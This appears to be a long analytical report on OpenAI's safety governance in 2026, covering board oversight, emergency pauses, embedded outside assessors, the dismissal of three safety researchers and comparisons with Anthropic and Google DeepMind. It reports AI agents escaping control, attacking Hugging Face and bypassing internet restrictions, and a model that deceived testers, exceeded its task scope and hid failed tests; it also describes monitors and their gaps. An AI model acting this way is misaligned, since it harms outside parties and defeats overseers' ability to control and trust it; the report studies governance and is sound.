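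As chair, Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and gets the same information as its members. OpenAI had already said that the committee would meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams, though it did not say who would choose them. Under the memorandum, the company must also provide the Foundation with the employees and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Kolter could probably use this to have an evaluator explain a test result to him without her manager's consent. That would give safety staff stronger access to the board than Lilian Weng had through her seat on the committee in 2024, when Altman was present, but it depends on a director knowing whom to ask for.

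It is less clear whether the committee approves launches or can only veto them. The memorandum describes a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters, which suggests that a launch needs the committee's approval. But under the Preparedness Framework, Altman decides and the board may reverse his decision, and OpenAI still referred readers to that rule in May 2026. The memorandum calls the right consistent with "current practice", so the committee may already have been approving major launches before the restructuring. Most likely, the managers show the committee their evidence before an important launch and don't go ahead if the committee objects. The contract would settle the question, and OpenAI had to give a copy to the attorney general.

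The committee has less written power over training than over releases. The memorandum mentions halting a release but not a training run. The approval right covers safety practices in "model development", which could include a run, but reviewing practices is different from approving each run. This gap matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

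It is also unclear how separate the Foundation's directors are from the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. All the others may serve on both. OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

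The attorneys general dealt with this partly by requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders, on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, regards this rule as the most important of the 20 concessions OpenAI made. But it would be hard to enforce, because a director who votes to launch a risky model to make money can say, and may well believe, that the launch serves the mission.

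Apart from the o1 review, there is little public evidence of how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the committee halted any launch. Perhaps the committee never objected to one, or managers fixed the problems it raised before it had to halt a launch. The directors might also have been too busy to find problems.

The memorandum gives the attorney general no say over individual launches, but he can go to court. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The defendants include the Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and the state wants injunctions and penalties. No court has ruled on the claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said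 the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. If the state wins, a judge could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which would be the first direct outside control over training in this account.

### Stopping a run that has already started

The August 2026 post introduced a rule for emergencies. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

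Under this rule, one of these alerts pauses the run unless someone proves that nothing is wrong. At a launch meeting, an evaluator with four worrying examples has to persuade the leadership to wait. The rule therefore puts the safety staff in a better position than they have anywhere else in the process, although the three teams share the decision and one of them is research.

The rule covers only likely security breaches, though, and a model that slowly learns to deceive its graders might never cause one. OpenAI also didn't say what happens if the teams disagree, or who allows the run to start again. At first the monitoring applied to reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol used tools. Monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it, so a research manager short of computing power would have a reason to want less monitoring.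 On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, which it called "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

OpenAI was also starting to ask for evidence before it let a large run continue. In August it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale, which in effect put a safety review between stages of training. By November the company was referring to its "safety cases", structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

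Suppose a team wants to continue a large run. Its safety case might claim that the model won't attack computers outside its test environment. The evidence could be that smaller models trained in the same way never tried to, that the monitors caught 98 of 100 attacks staged by staff, and that the environment has no route to the internet. A reviewer would look for the weakest part. The smaller models may not have been capable of attacking anything, so their good behaviour wouldn't show much. The monitors might also miss an attack that staff hadn't thought of. If the reviewer isn't satisfied, the team has to find better evidence or change the run.

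OpenAI did not say in its August post who would judge the evidence for resuming the held run, and how strict that review is depends on who does it. If alignment researchers write a safety case and Jain's evaluators check it, both groups probably answer to Glaese. If the usual rule from the Preparedness Framework applies, Altman or his designee makes the final decision.

### The embedded assessors

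On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will examine.

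| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI selects which staff it can interview |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unknown | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown | It covers one run, and the scope of a second, broader assessment is not settled |
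| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

All four assessors can get access to internal material, such as training data or unreleased versions of models, but only what OpenAI agrees each assessment needs. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI.) In many cases, OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams.

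Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly therefore can't do it through Apollo, because the company will know who came forward. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to more people.

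Apollo has better publication terms than the evaluators had in an earlier trial. For that trial, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

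Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. Suppose an engineer says her team skipped a test to save time. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can't report what she said, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule is the closest the published terms come to a dispute procedure. The accounts of the agreements don't mention an outside body that could settle a disagreement.

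They don't mention any rules on conflicts of interest either, which would matter most for Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's refusal shows some independence, but it will also help OpenAI debug its training runs, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work.

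He welcomed the assessments as a first step but concluded that they fell well short of Altman's promise, and the terms support that conclusion. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

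As thezvi also noted, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor might find that a model hides its reasoning and never learn whether the SAG had recommended against launching it. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to such a check, since it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Nothing in the reported terms lets any assessor delay a training run or a launch. Assessors can only advise OpenAI, though their ability to publish part of that advice gives it some added force.

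### Astra's route to launch

The decision to train Astra presumably belonged to Chen as head of research, since the framework doesn't assign it to anyone. Under the framework, the SAG judges whether a model may have reached the Critical level. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra may have reached it. In its post on 18 August, OpenAI did not say that the SAG had made this judgement, who had ordered the pause on many Astra jobs, or who would decide when they could resume.

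The table is based on the formal rules as of that summer. In it, a decider "leads research" if they are responsible for producing new models, as Chen and Glaese are.

| Step for Astra | Who decides or advises | Kind of power | Does that person lead research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin the training run | Probably Mark Chen | Approval | Yes |
| Test the model and report the results | Evaluators under Saachi Jain | Advice | No, but Jain's manager does |
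| Judge whether it may be Critical | SAG | A finding, with advice on what to do | Unknown, since the members are not public |
| Halt development and later resume it | Altman or his designee | Approval | Only if Altman designates a research leader |
| Pause a run after a security alert | Safety, security and research teams | A pause unless they can rule out a breach | One team of the three belongs to research |
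| Judge the safeguards before launch | SAG | Advice | Unknown |
| Launch the model | Altman or his designee | Approval | Only if Altman designates a research leader |
| Halt the launch | SSC | Veto, and possibly approval | No |

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical. That would have left part-time directors very little time to study the evidence, though Kolter had the right to follow the discussions from early August and probably did. The embedded assessors could not have helped them, because OpenAI announced the agreements more than ten weeks after the launch.

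Research leaders have more control over the start of this process than the end. Chen's organisation chooses how to train a model before the SAG or the directors see it, and Glaese manages the head of the team that tests it. If the evaluators miss a danger or understate it, Altman and Kolter can approve the launch even when both do their jobs well.

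## What did the events of 2026 show about the safety staff's independence?

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its training more than once, withheld a model that had failed alignment tests, and fired three safety researchers. These events are the best public evidence of how the safety staff fared after Mark Chen put them under a vice president of research in July. But OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that same month, and the attack probably influenced most of the decisions that followed, so nobody can tell from these events what effect the new reporting line had by itself.

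### Who started the pauses?

OpenAI does not appear to have named the person who ordered any of the stops in this table. The last column is an inference from what prompted each stop.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Who explained it | Did safety staff start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use online tools | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | Probably not |
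| 7 August | Astra work that fell short of a stricter security standard | Tests of Astra's cyber capability | OpenAI, in an unsigned post | Probably |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack, and a need to secure training environments | Jakub Pachocki and Sam Altman | Unknown |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Too little evidence of alignment and security | OpenAI, in unsigned posts | Unknown |
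| Late September | Training and tool use for the most capable models | An agent that got round internet restrictions | OpenAI, in a report | Unknown |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Saachi Jain | Probably |

The July stop was broad, but it came after the damage. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days after the attack. OpenAI then reviewed each research job before letting it resume. Safety staff hardly had to argue for the stop, because an outside company had supplied the evidence.

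The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The difference matters a lot for the decision test. If safety staff saw the signs and managers carried on anyway, the staff lacked the power to stop a dangerous test. If nobody saw them, even a safety lead with a veto would have had no reason to use it. OpenAI gave some support to "missed" when it conceded that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

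Safety staff have a better claim to have started the Astra slowdown. OpenAI acted after internal evaluations, which Jain's teams normally run, when it could not yet rule out a critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. A written rule like this makes the reporting line matter less, because an evaluator only has to persuade the people who apply the rule that the model may have crossed the threshold, rather than persuade a reluctant manager that a pause would be a good idea.

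Part of the slowdown had begun before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. By then, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had said at that week's Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The security staff may therefore have influenced the slowdown as much as the safety staff did.

The origin of the two-week pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pause at a press briefing, and Altman wrote on X, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress" (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI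 pauses frontier AI training*). OpenAI would hardly have stopped so much of its main work without the two men, though their statements don't prove that either made the decision. Jain or her manager, Mia Glaese, may have asked for the pause, but no one has reported that they did.

Forlini described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company said the work had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, which makes the pause better evidence than a promise would be. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure by then, because the attack was public and 394 of its employees had signed a petition for slower development. Its leaders might have ordered the pause even if the safety staff had said nothing.

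The restart would be a better test of the safety staff's power, because more people want to resume as a pause gets longer and the evidence is usually open to argument. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Public information doesn't establish whether Jain could have refused. If she could, she had real authority over training, but if she only gave an opinion, her position was much the same as before the attack.

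About three weeks later OpenAI had to stop again. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got round internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

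Under OpenAI's emergency rule from August, the safety, security and research teams could have stopped the first run themselves. The wider pause went well beyond that rule, so a senior executive probably approved it. It is unclear whether the agent was part of the run OpenAI restarted in August. If it was, whoever approved the restart was too optimistic about the new restrictions. A more independent reviewer might have withheld approval for longer or made the same mistake.

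The August changes are also relevant to the resources test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act. That would help alignment researchers, but OpenAI didn't say how much it was adding, and Superalignment's experience is a good reason not to count computing power until a team has received it.

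### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it said it had shelved the release. Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and it sometimes went beyond a task without asking for further instructions.

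A research manager could have argued, with some justification, for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning and fixing the problem in the next version. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, and customers want an agent that keeps trying. But an agent that keeps trying after every permitted route has failed may well try one that isn't permitted, so the improvement and the failure could be related. Jain herself spoke of a trade-off.

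The case is therefore the best evidence that safety findings could stop a launch under the merged structure. Researchers flagged the behaviour during testing, and OpenAI gave up the launch. It is less clear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he designated. Jain may have recommended it or made it as Altman's designee, or OpenAI may have asked her only to explain it because she was head of safety.

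The decision also hurt OpenAI less than most delays would. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong new model. An agent that misreports its work is both a worse product and a more dangerous one, and a scandal soon after the September pause would have been damaging. Research and product leaders therefore had their own reasons to hold the model back.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an independent safety lead would get a model like this withheld nine times out of ten, and a lead without much independence would do so seven times out of ten, because the company has other reasons to withhold it. Someone who had thought OpenAI equally likely to have either kind of lead should now raise the chance of an independent one from 50% to about 56% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)). What happened to a model that passed every commercial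 test and that only Jain wanted to stop would be much stronger evidence. None of the pauses or launches made public in 2026 clearly fits that description.

OpenAI's decision also applied only to release. Jain said the company keeps a particularly high bar for models that reach users, which implies that staff can use a less well-behaved model internally, where it could still do damage.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. His objection would stand even if OpenAI's safety staff passed all five tests of independence, because they would still work for the company that built the model.

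### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The following week the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's intentions from its written reasoning. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had fallen in Astra-class models and had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations and on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. Before joining OpenAI, he was a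 founding member of Apollo Research, which later became one of the company's outside assessors.

Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Campaigners used the word in the July petition, and OpenAI used it in August to describe its own pause. Some press accounts credit all three with investigating the attack, but their letter mentions such work only by Korbak and Balesni.

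Each of them described a different reason for being fired. Korbak wrote on X that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. (He did not name the head of safety, but OpenAI had used that title for Jain in August.) He was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak replied that talking to METR had been his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

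Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any. In the letter, he said he had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable, had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

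In Wang's case, the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, and could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She wrote that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

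The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. Colleagues had apparently heard another allegation, about a shared board-level memo, but the three said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Much of the letter is about the staff who remained. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that people could no longer tell what might get them fired. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve monitorability, and set out clearly how employees may work with safety organisations. They also asked it to circulate the letter internally.

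### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered on 9 October with a post titled "A note from our research leaders". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full text. The research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They also said they had supported the three researchers' work and were deeply sad about the outcome.

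OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its rules more than once and had mishandled information outside their work with an outside evaluation group as well as within it. This conflicts with Korbak's statement that his contact with METR was the only reason anyone gave him. The investigators may have found more than his managers told him at the meeting. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private and would not argue the details in public. METR declined to comment.

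The research leaders largely agreed with the letter's recommendations. They said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that preserving monitorability would need a commitment from the whole industry. The three had feared that the dismissals would end OpenAI's work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. However, METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed, according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement that thezvi quotes.

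The three had written to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, but the public reply came from research leaders. An unnamed research leader had already told staff in an internal memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, so research managers were answering the letter before it became public. They may have replied only because they had employed the three and were the natural people to explain the dismissals. But the letter was partly a complaint about those managers' decisions, and an answer to that complaint would have carried more weight coming from the committee.

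The committee does not appear to have replied publicly by December 2026. It may have examined the investigation privately and found nothing wrong, or decided that individual dismissals were not part of its job. No court, regulator or independent investigator seems to have published a finding on the dismissals either.

### What the dismissals say about dissent

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and their warnings may have made managers less willing to forgive them. To find out, one would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled information in similar ways but had not criticised its safety work. OpenAI has not published anything that would show this.

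Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT staff and her message to the executive would have left records. If her account is complete, it is hard to see why a company so forgiving of honest mistakes would fire her. OpenAI says the letter leaves things out but has not said what they are.

The fact that all three worked on sensitive safety questions is weak evidence of retaliation. People who deal with outside safety groups handle confidential material and have more chances to break the rules on sharing it. They are also more likely than most employees to have concerns about safety. Even if OpenAI enforced its rules fairly, the people it fired for sharing information would often be people who had raised concerns.

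The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Suppose an evaluator wants to ask a METR researcher whether a strange test result is worth worrying about. She knows that OpenAI fired METR's main technical contact, and she has heard that nobody gave him the details. She can't tell whether he was fired for something she does every week, so she waits for a lawyer to approve the question or doesn't ask it. OpenAI could reduce this effect by setting clearer rules, as the three requested, without publishing anyone's employment record.

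The number of staff who reacted in this way is unknown. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the three say their former colleagues became afraid to speak, and that Wang warned employees on X that those who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". These are claims by people in a dispute with their former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo had also described a chilling effect in 2024, though on publishing research. In OpenAI's favour, hundreds of its employees had signed the July petition, and there is no public sign that it punished them for signing.

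Balesni's account also bears on board access. If he discussed his work with board members while still employed, at least one safety researcher could reach directors without waiting for a formal meeting. But the rumour about a board-level memo suggests that information passing between staff and directors had begun to arouse suspicion. Neither point shows whether the committee would protect an employee who brought it bad news.

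The case is even weaker evidence about the reporting line. The head of safety apparently told Korbak that he had lost the company's trust, but that doesn't show whether she, Glaese, Chen or someone else decided to fire him. A safety organisation completely separate from research would also need confidentiality rules, and might fire people who broke them.

### Robinson's resignation and the claims about culture

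David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned and wrote an essay about the company's culture for The Atlantic. Some outlets wrongly called him head of Safety Systems, a job that Johannes Heidecke and then Jain held in 2026.

Robinson's essay is relevant to the dissent test, and he signed it, whereas many accounts of OpenAI's culture come from anonymous sources. But he chose to leave, so his departure is not evidence that OpenAI punishes people who object. Because he published the essay after resigning, it also can't show whether managers would have listened to the same points while he worked there. He presumably learned more in his job about what the company tells the public than about who can stop a training run.

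The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored employees who warned that its security was too weak. This is the closest thing in the public record to an internal disagreement that the people asking for more caution lost. But it concerned security, which Altman had apparently handed to Greg Brockman in March, so it is little evidence of how research leaders treated the safety staff.

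California's lawsuit makes the broadest claim about culture. The Attorney General alleges that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it continued testing despite evidence of weak safeguards. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the complaint's introduction doesn't give the number of tests or the seriousness of each incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, while the state accuses it of refusing to provide detailed information.

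If the case goes to trial, the state could obtain messages showing whether safety staff warned their managers before the attack and how the managers responded. Most of those messages would date from when Heidecke still ran Safety Systems and probably reported directly to Chen, before Chen's July reorganisation.

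## Does placing safety inside research weaken it or make it more effective?

Putting safety staff inside research probably helps them find and fix problems early. It probably also makes it harder for them to stop a launch that research leaders want.

### Why integration might work better

The best argument for integration is that it lets safety researchers find problems early, when they are easier to fix. A safety researcher who works beside the training team may notice in the second week of a run that a coding agent has started to hide failed tests. She and the person who set the reward can change it that afternoon. An evaluator in a separate department may first see the model two weeks before launch. By then, the same fix would mean repeating much of the training, so everyone has a reason to settle for a filter that catches the worst cases.

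Mark Chen relied on this argument in July 2026, when he promised safety staff an earlier role in decisions. He had already told the Financial Times that OpenAI's science gets better when its research is tied to products in use, because researchers get feedback sooner and learn faster, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). He was talking about long-term research in general, but a safety researcher who sees how customers break a model should learn faster too. But according to the same article, researchers outside language models had their funding requests refused or cut, and the same could happen to safety work that doesn't help the next release.

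Sharing tools also saves effort. If the training team changes its code, a separate safety team may spend a week repairing its own tests. Embedded staff can add a small experiment to a run that is happening anyway, while a separate team would have to request computing power for a new one. Superalignment, a separate team, reportedly got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised.

In May 2024, The Information published "Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea", in which several unnamed AI safety experts said that isolating Superalignment might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". If researchers expect a safety team to object, they may stop telling it about half-finished ideas, and the team then learns of them too late to influence them. The article also raised a doubt about the reorganization, which seemed to put more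 power directly under Sam Altman.

A supporter of separation could accept nearly all of this and reply that the benefits come from access. OpenAI could give evaluators every early version of a model, the training code and a seat at planning meetings, and still let someone outside research set their pay. This is a good reply, but evaluators may get less access in practice than they were promised when people are busy. A training researcher with a deadline may take a week to answer an evaluator from another department, while a shared manager can tell the researcher to answer today. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether evaluators can keep good access without a shared manager.

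### Why separation might work better

Mia Glaese's job covers both research and safety. A manager in that position can weaken safety work without suppressing a finding. She might move an evaluator from a strange test result to urgent work on the next model, or leave the result out of a crowded summary for Chen. She might give a better year-end review to a colleague who helped move the launch forward. Each decision would be easy to defend. But after a year or two, the evaluators would know which findings their manager welcomes, and some would stop pursuing the others.

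The directors might never hear of a disagreement like this, because nobody would have refused a formal request. In July, The Next Web described critics who argued that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argues that Chen named the speed of development as the problem and then treated it as unchangeable. The newsletter objects that when Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety researcher, publicly acknowledged GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviour, OpenAI responded by reorganising instead of slowing its releases. It is an opinion piece, and OpenAI had probably been planning the reorganisation before Carroll's remark. OpenAI did slow down in August, but by then its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The complaint is still fair about the memo, since better coordination does not give evaluators more time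 to test a model.

Supporters of integration can reply that research leaders are not always in a hurry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, listed OpenAI's chief research officer and chief scientist among the signatories of a July 2026 letter on pacing AI. A safety lead might do better under Chen, if he is sympathetic, than under an independent executive whom the researchers ignore. But signing a letter about the whole industry is easier than delaying one's own model, and Chen's successor may be less sympathetic.

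Separating safety from research also doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the safety lead reports to Altman, who wants new models too. Removing it would require the lead to report to a manager or board committee with no stake in the release date.

### What evidence would decide between them

Counting formal objections to launches would not help an outsider much in judging whether integration works. Objections should become rarer if it works, because staff fix problems during training, but also if it discourages dissent.

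A calculation separates the two effects. Let *f* be the share of serious flaws that staff fix during training, and *s* the share of the remaining flaws that the company delays a launch to fix. The share that reaches the public is (1 − *f*) × (1 − *s*). The example below uses invented numbers for a company whose models develop 20 serious flaws a year.

| Structure | *f* | *s* | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|
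| Safety inside research | 75% | 40% | 3 |
| Separate safety department | 40% | 75% | 3 |
| Embedded builders with separate reviewers | 75% | 75% | About 1 |

The first two structures do equally well here but fail in different ways, and the flaws they release might not be equally bad. Under any structure, staff will tend to fix the easy flaws during training, so those left at launch will often be hard to fix, and some of those will be the most dangerous. That makes *s* more important than it would seem from counting flaws alone.

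OpenAI could estimate both numbers from its own records. For each serious finding, it would need the date someone first saw it, the evaluator's original rating, the rating that reached the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and what happened to the model. If Chen is right, the time from finding to repair should have fallen since July. If the critics are right, ratings should tend to get milder as they pass through research managers, and outside testers should more often find serious problems that OpenAI had called minor.

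Even these records would need careful reading, because the attack on Hugging Face made everyone at OpenAI more cautious in the same month as the reorganisation. The ratings would be the most useful part, because greater caution should not make managers soften their evaluators' findings. Any softening after July would therefore be hard to attribute to the attack.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange it

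Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than Saachi Jain has at OpenAI, although research and technical leaders have held the post. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and oversees whether the safety work gets enough resources. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether any development or launch that depends on it can go ahead.

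Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who stayed on as chief technology officer. The policy's governance rules do not name the current holder or the officer's manager. If Kaplan still has the job, he presumably answers to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who is supposed to share the decision with him. The rules don't cover what happens if they disagree.

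By the appointment test, this is no better than OpenAI's arrangement. Anthropic relies more on making it hard to keep a disagreement quiet:

- The chief executive and the officer must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.
- If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.
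- At least 200 employees see the report without redactions.
- Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a director.

In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. A co-founder can be the Responsible Scaling Officer, even though a co-founder presumably owns shares in the company and so could not meet the standard set for reviewers.

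The usefulness of the officer's power also depends on the rules he applies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The 2026 policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it remains free to pause at other times. An officer with a strong formal position could therefore approve a model that the earlier rules would have stopped.

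Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives part of its review to executives outside research. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page lists chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president of responsibility Helen King as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research and projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, was also its head of governance, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

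Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads a second group, the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. Google DeepMind (2025) said the council makes recommendations. Legg has a research title, but that doesn't mean he is responsible for delivering new models.

Neither council appears to have the final word on a launch. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, but does not say who sits on it. If research leaders dominate the forum, they could overrule Ibrahim's council on whether to release a model. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes directors of its parent company, Alphabet. That council advises on long-term risks and opportunities, so an evaluator would be unlikely to take a problem there two days before a launch.

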